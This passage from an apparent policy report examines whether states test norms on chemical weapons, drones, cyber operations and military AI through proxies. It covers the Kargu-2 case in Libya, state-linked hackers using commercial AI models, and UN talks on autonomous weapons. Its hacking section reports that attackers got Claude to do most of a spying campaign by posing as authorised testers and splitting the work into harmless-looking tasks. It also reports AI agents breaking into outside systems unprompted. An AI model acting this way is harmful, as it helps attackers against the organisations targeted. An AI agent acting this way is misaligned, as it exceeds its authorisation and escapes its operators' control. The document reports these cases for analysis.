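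*Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, presents Navalny's death as a result of earlier impunity. Russia had faced sanctions for poisoning him with a Novichok agent in 2020, so it had reason to think it could withstand the penalty for another attempt. But it also obviously wanted to be rid of him, and it said he had died of natural causes. A government that hides the cause of a death is trying to avoid a response rather than provoke one to learn from it.

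The penalties so far are narrow. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russians over the development of the toxin, according to Radio Azattyq, and Britain did the same to two research workers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. The OPCW's director-general rejected the idea that an unusual poison might fall outside the Convention, which covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people, whatever its origin.

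In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about CS, a tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have made three visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield, but they did not say who had used it. The director-general says that the 2018 decision lets the OPCW create a system for naming attackers only in Syria, and that its members would have to decide on one for any other country. Britain disagrees, and the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* endorsed Ukraine's request for help in identifying perpetrators and supported calls for the OPCW to do so under its existing mandates.

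In November 2026 the OPCW published, at Ukraine's request, a 79-page report on Ukraine's own investigation, which blamed Russian troops for a CS attack near Illinka in September 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons, most recently in July, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026).

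Tear gas would suit a probe, because it is the mildest chemical that the Convention forbids in war and soldiers can claim to have misunderstood the rules. But Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). If even a fraction of that is accurate, Russian troops are using tear gas as a routine weapon, and they and their commanders must have learned long ago whatever they wanted to know about the response. Russia has faced some diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes, UNN reports.

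The evidence on Sudan is weaker. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, but it published little to support this. The first public evidence came that autumn from the broadcaster France 24. Human Rights Watch, in *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, says this evidence indicates that the army may have used chlorine twice in September 2024. A year later, American newspapers published documents that appeared to show the army making and storing chlorine weapons. Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) notes that the documents came from security officials of an unnamed Middle Eastern country. Their origin matters because several governments in the region support one side or the other in the war.

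Former OPCW officials also interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. They found the accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible and consistent but could not identify the chemical or conclude that anyone had used it as a weapon, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Sudan denies the allegations, and its own committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States added more sanctions that month and called on Sudan to give the OPCW full access. The OPCW cannot investigate on its own initiative, and said in March that it had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. Sudan will lose its seat on the Executive Council in May 2027. The allegations may have contributed, but Rwanda will lose its seat at the same time.

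If the army did use chlorine, Sudan resembles Syria, where a government also used a deniable chemical against an armed group that threatened to defeat it. The only recent allegation against a possible proxy comes from Yemen. *Houthis suspected of using chemical weapons in Taiz* (Wahab, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the authorities in Taiz accused the Houthis of using toxic substances and asked for a UN investigation. According to The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026), government forces reported suffocation and loss of consciousness among civilians. Those symptoms do not identify the cause, and no public evidence connects Iran to the incident.

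### Drones, cyber operations and chemical weapons compared

| Sign of probing | Drones | Cyber operations | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy uses the capability before the sponsor does so openly | Yes, for long-range attacks on other countries | Mostly no; state services carried out the gravest attacks on infrastructure first | No; states mostly used their own forces and agents |
| Sponsor could have acted itself | Probably against Saudi Arabia, but not easily inside Yemen | Often, though skilled hackers are scarce | Yes, and it usually did |
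| Act falls near the edge of a norm | Rarely; the main rules were explicit | Often | Rarely in law, though chlorine and tear gas have lawful uses |
| Sponsor expands or stops according to the response | Little sign of it in Iran's supply of weapons | One good example, Russia's arrests of ransomware suspects in 2022 | Strong in Syria, but without a proxy |
| Documents or testimony of intent to learn | None; one disputed account of Abqaiq suggests a wish to limit escalation | None in the published leaks and indictments | None published so far |

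No column in the table contains most of the signs. The drone record has the best example of a proxy going first, and the chemical record has the best example of a state adjusting to the response, but that state was not using a proxy. Treating the three as one pattern would combine evidence from different governments with different motives.

The norms differ in clarity, which explains part of the contrast. A cyber operation can stay near the edge of a norm because governments have not agreed on what counts as damage to infrastructure or how much control makes a hacker a proxy. The arms embargo on the Houthis and the ban on chemical weapons leave much less doubt about what is forbidden. The ban's clarity did not stop Syria from testing the response, because the governments that might enforce it had been less clear about what they would do. Obama's red line was vaguer than the Convention, which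 left Syria uncertain about American policy.

The quality of fact-finding affects both how states behave and how much outsiders can see. The OPCW has laboratories, inspectors and, for Syria, the power to name attackers. The UN's experts on Yemen can trace a drone's parts to a supplier but can seldom identify who ordered an attack. No international body like either of these investigates cyber operations, and most attributions come from governments that keep much of their evidence secret. Syria's adjustments may stand out partly because investigators have dated its attacks carefully. An equally good record of Russia's or Iran's decisions might reveal similar adjustments, or show more convincingly that there were none.

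Penalties probably explain more of the difference between the three records than any other factor. American missiles hit the Syrian state itself within days of a chemical attack, and Syria changed its behaviour to some extent. In Yemen, most of the bombs fell on the Houthis rather than on Iran, and Iran kept supplying the group. Penalties for cyber operations came late and fell mainly on individual hackers, many of whom Russia protected. This pattern is consistent with proxies protecting their sponsors mainly by taking the punishment. However, the governments also had different amounts at stake, and Syria was a far weaker target than Russia.

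## AI in the hands of proxies and deniable actors so far

The record on AI is shorter and more disputed than the records on drones, cyber operations and chemical weapons. Asking whether a state used a proxy to test a norm on AI first requires establishing that the attack involved AI, that the attacker was a proxy and that a sponsor directed it. At least one of these points is unproven in most reported cases, and all three may be unproven in the best-known case, in Libya.

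### Kargu-2 drones in Libya

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey signed a military agreement with that government in November, then sent it frigates, air defences, drones and advisers. The government's forces went on the offensive in March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's men away from Tripoli by early June.

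A year after the retreat, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons had been programmed to strike "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

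The panel's wording supports a much weaker claim than several publications made around the start of June 2021, when they reported that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

The panel's sentence about the retreat lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or", so it does not establish that a Kargu-2 hit anyone. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase describes Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and neither paragraph attributes a death to the Kargu-2. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross, reprints an article from The Verge that presents these as casualties among Haftar's forces.

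The phrase about data connectivity is also ambiguous. A drone that does not require a link to its operator may still have one, and "remotely engaged" suggests that people at a distance had some part in the attacks. Even if the operators cut the link, the drone could have flown to coordinates someone entered, followed a truck an operator had already picked out on a screen, or searched an area and chosen a target itself. The word "find" points to the last of these, but the panel did not say what the drones were looking for or how they recognised it.

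UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold. If the drones could distinguish many kinds of target and carry out every step of a strike, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked onto and tracked targets by camera, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR thinks their capabilities were probably somewhere in between.

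The panel was not trying to settle this question, because its job was to record breaches of the embargo. For that it needed to show only that Turkey had sent the drones, and it held Turkey responsible for doing so. Its table of transfers lists the Kargu-2 as a "loitering munition", a broader term for weapons that wait over an area before they strike. The table also lists an Israeli-made Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without an operator's help. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and can choose among radars without modern AI, so proof that a weapon selected its own target would not prove that it used AI.

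Specialists disagree about how much the panel's account shows. Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on drones, thought it heavily implied that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning in the attack. But he also told George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that "we don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that the government's forces were also firing howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon.

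Turkey denied that the drones had attacked autonomously. İsmail Demir, then head of its defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but that procedure would not settle the matter if Libyans were operating the drones. The EurAsian Times reported that the head of the manufacturer, STM, said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the drone carries it out. STM had an obvious reason to deny the story, but it also had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when it advertised machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people. STM (2026) announced that a swarm of 20 Kargu drones had destroyed targets "fully autonomously" in a Turkish exercise, but this came after six more years of development since the fighting around Tripoli.

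The Tripoli government's forces are also doubtful proxies. They included militias and relied heavily on Turkish help, but they fought for a UN-recognised government that had openly invited Turkey in. If Turkey was complicit in an unlawful attack, the relevant rule would be Article 16, on help from one state to another. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* notes that the panel did not say whether anyone had used the drones unlawfully.

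Turkey did more than deliver weapons. The panel wrote that Turkish advisers had made the government's planning more professional and that Turks operated some of the equipment for intercepting signals. The panel did not say who launched the Kargu-2s or who decided to send them after the retreating convoys.

### AI on militias' drones

Iran's allies have used drones far more often than the Tripoli government did, but there is little public evidence that AI guided the drones. Small Wars Journal's *The Houthi Model* (2025) describes a ten-drone Houthi attack on the Saudi oil field at Shaybah in 2019 as "swarm-like". In a true swarm, the drones exchange information and adjust to one another. But ten drones can also arrive together if someone sets their routes and times their launches, which takes planning but no AI.

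The most damaging attacks by Iran's other allies did not require AI either. In January 2024 a drone from an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. That October a Hezbollah drone killed four Israeli soldiers in the dining hall of a training base. Both targets were buildings at fixed locations, which a drone can reach by satellite navigation. A hit on a moving ship would be stronger evidence of AI, but an operator can steer a drone by camera, and many merchant ships broadcast their positions.

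The same caution applies to Sudan. In September 2026, according to allAfrica, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both the army and the Rapid Support Forces had used drones to commit serious violations, including war crimes. The mission also found that the attacks now reached far beyond the front lines, but a long-range drone can do this without recognising anything on the ground.

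In November 2025 the UN's Working Group on the use of mercenaries warned that states were increasingly using mercenaries and private military companies as "proxy actors", including to operate drones, according to JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of ‘proxy actors’* (2025). It then chose AI and other new technology as the subject of a report to the Human Rights Council's September 2026 session (A/HRC/63/31). In its call for evidence, which Small Wars Journal (2026) published, the group warned that private security companies were combining AI with surveillance technology, and that mercenaries were flying drones and teaching both state forces and armed groups to use them. These trends are separate, because a contractor can train a militia to fly drones that have no AI, or use AI to sift intercepted phone calls without handling a weapon.

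The more specific reports of AI choosing targets concern states' own forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with AI. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without any human decision to strike. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in showing what such drones can do. Ukraine has not confirmed his claim, and its stated policy is not to field such weapons.

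If the story is true, Ukraine could keep the attack deniable without a proxy. Soldiers under attack have few ways to tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one, and a drone that cuts its link to the operator may leave no operator's log or video. The first public report came about two years after the attack.

UNIDIR predicted in 2021 that the first to use such weapons would be actors willing to accept unreliable weapons and the harm they might do, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing them. Militias and states fighting for survival both fit that description, but so far the evidence points more to states.

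### Hacking with commercial AI models

The evidence of AI use in state-linked hacking is much better, because the companies that provide AI models can see what their users ask for. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases.

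The attackers got Claude to help by pretending to work for a security company running authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered.

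Anthropic's records are strong evidence that the hackers used AI, but weaker evidence of who they were. Anthropic said it was highly confident that a state had sponsored them, but it named no ministry, military unit or company. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little for others to check. The group could have been a contractor like i-Soon, or a unit of the Chinese state, in which case it was not a proxy.

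In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that, while running on a victim's computer, sent requests to an AI model and received instructions for collecting files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. If that is right, a state unit was trying out the new technique itself rather than through a proxy.

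i-Soon appears to have used AI too. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and fixing code. Microsoft called one of them Charcoal Typhoon. When the US Justice Department charged i-Soon's employees a year later, it gave Charcoal Typhoon as one of several names that researchers used for the company's hackers. The contractor was therefore experimenting with AI at about the same time as Russian military intelligence, which was behind another of the five groups.

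State units and contractors are not always separate. In February 2026 Google reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had used Google's Gemini model to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against particular American targets. According to American charges from 2024, APT31 worked through a Wuhan company that was a front for the provincial state security department. An investigator who found only the company's name might mistake the group for a contractor.

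Hackers who use a commercial model give a foreign company a record of their work, which may make their involvement harder to deny. A state could avoid this by running a model on its own computers. China's agencies have good domestic models, but the group in the Anthropic case used an American one. Perhaps it wanted the best tool available, or expected nobody to notice.

### Contractors who run influence campaigns

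The clearest case of a sponsor directing a proxy that used AI is Doppelganger, a propaganda campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers and filled the copies with false articles. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, worked on the campaign. In May 2024 OpenAI said that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to write and translate articles and comments. That September the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and published notes of meetings at which officials from Russia's presidential administration had discussed the work with the contractors. The department said the companies involved had acted under the Russian administration's direction and control.

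Investigators lack this kind of evidence for Iran's drones. But the AI made little difference to what the company was doing. Doppelganger began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and a false article does much the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it.

Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv, is a similar case. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Stoic had used its models to write comments about the war in Gaza and invent biographies for fake accounts. A few days later The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid the company about $2 million for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers. The ministry denied involvement.

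Some companies use AI to manage fake accounts as well as to write for them. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. Claude decided when each account should comment on, share or ignore a post. The campaigns promoted the interests of clients in several countries and resembled state operations, but Anthropic could not confirm that any government had paid for them. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described AI-generated personas and work directed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

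Officials also seek AI help with covert influence operations themselves, rather than through proxies. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The same user had also asked it to edit reports on covert operations against critics of the Chinese government.

### Calling an attack a malfunction

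AI could also make an attack deniable without a proxy. In 2026 several companies' AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. A government whose agent broke into a foreign power company could cite these incidents and claim that its agent had also acted without instructions.

None of the governments or companies in the cases above used this defence. Turkey and STM insisted instead that a person had been in control. The defence would be awkward for weapons because many governments want a norm that people must keep control over the use of force. A state that blamed an autonomous drone for an attack would be admitting that it had let the drone operate without enough control, which the norm would forbid. The defence is more useful in hacking, because the norm there concerns the damage to the power company,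 not how closely anyone supervised the software.

Governments have previously blamed technical problems for incursions that did not involve AI. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan without killing anyone, and India blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. India's inquiry later found that officers had broken procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. When Russian drones entered Poland in 2025, Belarus suggested that jamming had sent them off course, but Poland did not believe this.

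A state that blames a malfunction, instead of making the usual denial, admits that the weapon or software was its own and disputes only that it meant to attack. Even perfect evidence of where the attack came from would not disprove this claim, so investigators would need to know what instructions the AI agent had received.

The plea of accident also becomes more credible as real accidents become more common. Suppose other governments think there is a 10% chance that a certain state wants to attack foreign power companies through AI agents, in which case it would certainly do so once a year. If it has no such aim, it still has a 5% chance each year of causing such an attack by accident. After one attack, the other governments should put the chance that the state meant it at about 69%. If the yearly chance of an accident is 30% instead, that figure falls to 27%.

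These numbers are invented, but the effect resembles one in Baliga and colleagues' model, where an aggressive state draws suspicion away from the other suspects. Here careless companies would draw suspicion away from states. This effect would weaken with repeated attacks. With a 30% chance of an accident each year, a second attack the next year would raise the suspicion to 55%, and a third the year after to 80%. Other governments could also demand that the state switch the agents off, and a refusal would make the attacks look deliberate.

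The plea would not help much in law if the agent belonged to an army or a ministry. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders, and the articles on state responsibility do not generally require intent, although some particular obligations do. The case is harder if the agent belongs to a contractor. Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to copy a hospital's emails, and the contractor's AI agent goes on to shut down the hospital's computers. The ministry could argue that it neither ordered the shutdown nor controlled the operation. The contractor could say the same about its agent, so no person would have ordered the act that broke the law.

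### Whether any of these cases was a probe

| Case | Did it involve AI? | Was the user a proxy? | Did a sponsor direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Possibly; no proof that a drone chose its targets | Doubtful; forces of a recognised government | Turkey supplied and advised; control of the attacks unproven |
| Drones of Iran's allies and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces | No good public evidence | Yes, with varying independence | Seldom established |
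| Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Reported by one developer | No | No separate sponsor |
| Spying campaign with Claude, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| i-Soon, by 2024 | Yes, for routine tasks | Yes | Some jobs; others on its own initiative |
| Russian software that queried an AI model, 2025 | Yes | No, if the attribution is right | No separate sponsor |
| Social Design Agency, by 2024 | Yes, for text | Yes | Yes, according to the US |
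| Stoic, 2024 | Yes, for text | Yes | Yes, according to press reports; Israel denied it |

The evidence is reasonably good on all three points only for the two influence campaigns, and they are poor candidates for a test of a norm on AI. Russia and Israel wanted to change opinions about a war, so they hired companies whose business was influencing opinion, and those companies used a tool that millions of people were using.

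The order of events does not suggest that states let proxies use AI first. Russia's and Ukraine's own forces are the most likely early users of drones that choose targets with AI, and state units and contractors began using language models at about the same time. Libya is the one possible exception, but only if the Kargu-2s selected their own targets and the Tripoli government was Turkey's proxy.

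The sponsors could often have acted without a proxy. Turkey makes the Kargu, and China and Russia employ hackers who use the same kinds of AI model as their contractors do. The sponsors may therefore have used proxies to test norms, but a government might also hire a contractor just to get more work done. The cases also provide little evidence of how states act near the limits of a norm on AI. States had not agreed on any specific limit on autonomous weapons when the fighting in Libya took place, and the hackers' use of AI made no difference to which rules, if any, they broke.

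There is no sign yet that a sponsor changed how its proxies used AI because of how others responded. In Libya, the public reaction came about a year after the fighting around Tripoli, too late to inform Turkey's decisions in that campaign. It was also a reaction to what journalists thought had happened. Elsewhere, the quickest response was usually a company closing the accounts it had found. A government can learn from this how well one company monitors its customers, but hardly anything about whether other states would impose a penalty.

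The Social Design Agency's leaked files come closest to showing how a sponsor might learn from the response to a proxy's work. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and found that the company collected Western reports exposing its work and presented them as proof that it was having an effect. The company had a contract to keep, so it had good reason to report condemnation as success. That made it an unreliable source for any Russian officials who wanted to know how other governments would enforce a norm.

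## The rules on military AI that could be probed

States have agreed on more rules for military AI since the fighting in Libya in 2020, but mostly in texts without legal force. A government can probe those agreements only on the points they cover, so it matters how much they cover, which states accept them and whether they apply to proxies.

### What the expert group agreed

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. Iran and North Korea have not joined, nor have Libya, Syria and Yemen, where outside powers have backed armed groups.

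Between 2024 and 2026 an expert group of the parties met for 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument", material for a future agreement that might or might not be binding. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting the following week at which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlined the contents. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons and confirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them. They include some prohibitions and require "control and human judgement" to ensure that any use complies with the law. They also list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

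Much of this restates existing law. The chair's draft of December 2025, for example, prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, which the law already forbids with any weapon. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked in August 2026 for two additions that would go further. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow the use of autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

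The group instead removed material in its final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames several states, including Russia and the United States. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability would probably have mattered most to anyone investigating an attack by a proxy.

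The definition determines which weapons the other rules cover. Hours before the group adopted it, the chair put on record how delegations understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon counts as autonomous if it *is capable of* operating that way, whatever its designers intended, so a supplier can't exempt a drone by calling its autonomous mode a backup. The definition covers a weapon if soldiers can give it a category of target, such as trucks, and let it choose which ones to attack. It seems to exclude weapons that can attack only targets soldiers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

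### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group left the next step to a review conference of all the parties, which met in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night the majority made repeated concessions, and by two in the morning the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

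Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

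### What the main powers want

At the September meeting, Russia said existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. It agreed that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States was more enthusiastic about the group's work. It praised the definition and the passages on control and human judgement, and asked for a multi-year mandate to clarify how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they implement that law. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions at the review conference.

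China said less, but it supports developing rules for new technologies within the Convention, under a mandate that all the parties can accept. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these, for example, as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched. The description was so narrow that a ban might cover hardly any real weapons.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Its supporters argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always stay in control, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. A coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays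 reporting by the Guardian.

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations in September. By November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98, including some that were only open to the idea. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries have expressed support for a binding instrument. None of these figures shows how many governments would punish a breach. A majority of the Convention's parties could call a negotiating conference without consensus, but a treaty made that way would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

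### Resolutions, summits and a promise about nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, but its resolutions on this subject are only recommendations. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted in December 2025, called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the committee vote the month before, 156 states supported the resolution and five opposed it, including Russia and the United States. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against the previous year's resolution, so American opposition was new. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

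A series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the most powerful states. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

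The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Nearly sixty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise that their armed forces will use AI lawfully, train the people who operate it, test it for well-defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, report that critics mainly fault this declaration and the summit in The Hague for not defining "responsible" AI. They also point out that some governments endorse norms to improve their reputation without changing their behaviour.

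The most specific promise is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024. Their statement covers only that decision and is not a treaty. A government could keep the promise while using AI to interpret radar data and warn its leaders of an attack, even though a false warning might lead them to launch. The promise is also hard to probe through a proxy, since no government is likely to give a militia any part in launching its nuclear weapons.

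### What the texts say about proxies

These texts mainly cover states' own armed forces. Where they mention other groups, they mostly treat them as a danger to states rather than as their partners. The principles that the expert group agreed on in 2019 include considering the risk that terrorist groups might acquire autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution expresses concern about the spread of such weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". A militia that receives drones from its sponsor is a non-state actor, but the resolution creates no duty not to arm it.

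The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closer to addressing the problem. It would have had states refrain from transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL", the law of armed conflict. This test applies to the weapon, whoever receives it. A drone that recognises tanks would pass because an army could use it lawfully in an empty desert, even if the militia receiving it planned to use it in a crowded city. By contrast, the Convention's 1996 protocol on landmines forbids transferring mines to anyone except a state or an authorised state agency.

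The draft also required states to prevent and suppress violations committed by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. This would cover a contractor at home but usually not a militia abroad. Another clause provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The militia would therefore be responsible for its own attack, but the general rules, including effective control, would still determine whether its sponsor was also responsible.

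The group made many changes between December and September, so the negotiators considered these clauses but may not have accepted all of them. Even a binding protocol might not apply to some of the best-known proxies. A 2001 amendment lets the Convention's rules bind every side in a civil war, but only in the territory of a state that has accepted them. Yemen has not joined the Convention, so a new protocol would not automatically bind the Houthis there.

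| Text | Legal force | Major powers that have not backed it | Relevance to proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's elements, 2026 | None of its own | None, but they interpret it differently | Restates the law of armed conflict, which also binds armed groups |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Recommendation | Russia, United States | Concern about spread to non-state actors |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Political promise | China, Russia | Concern that AI could help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction |
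| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Political promise | China, Russia | Promises cover the endorsers' own armed forces |
| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Political promise | Russia | None |

### Openings for a prober

States have not agreed how much human control is enough. A militia commander might mark an area on a map and tell a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there in the next six hours. The commander would have chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but not the particular vehicle. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu, put on record in September that "control and human judgement" adds no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, so it might well accept these instructions as sufficient. A government that believes humans must always remain in control might not, and a sponsor could learn from such an attack how many governments take the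 stricter view.

States could also probe the line between autonomous weapons and decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person who decides whether to strike. Such software falls outside the expert group's definition if a person has to intervene before each attack, but that intervention may be very brief. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by software. The army said that analysts checked each target independently. People on the ground can't tell whether a machine chose a strike or a person approved it in seconds.

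A militia accused of using an autonomous weapon could therefore claim that a fighter had approved every target. Sweijs and Romansky say compliance can be checked by examining what a system can do or by monitoring how people use it. Investigators who capture a drone with its software intact may be able to show that it could choose its own targets, which is enough to meet the expert group's definition. To show that nobody was in control, they would still need evidence of how the militia had used it, and the only witnesses may be the militia's own fighters.

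The militia may also have changed the weapon. France and the United States both said in September that the group still had work to do on reviewing modified systems. A sponsor could supply a drone that needs an operator and leave the militia to install software that chooses targets. The sponsor could then deny having supplied an autonomous weapon, even if its engineers had made the change easy.

Some commitments also depend on who uses the AI, and where. The Political Declaration covers endorsing states' armed forces, so it does not clearly apply to an intelligence agency or a contractor working for one. The expert group limited its elements to the law of armed conflict. If a proxy used an autonomous drone to kill a dissident outside an armed conflict, the killing would violate other laws, but these elements would not apply. The sponsor would learn how other governments respond to an assassination,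 but perhaps little about whether they object to a machine choosing when to strike.

### Whether there is anything to learn

George and Smoke argued that ambiguous commitments invite limited probes. If they are right, there is reason to expect probes of the rules on military AI, because almost every commitment on it is ambiguous. Most governments say they want limits, but none has announced what it would do to a state that ignored them. A sponsor might reasonably expect a mild response, and would have several years to act before any binding rule took effect.

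The opposite argument is that governments do not need to test a norm that major powers have openly declined to strengthen. They can learn from UN transcripts that Russia sees no need for new restrictions. Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used drones that choose targets with AI, and the United States has reportedly relied on AI in its operations against Iran. Other governments can watch the response to these uses without taking a risk or involving a proxy.

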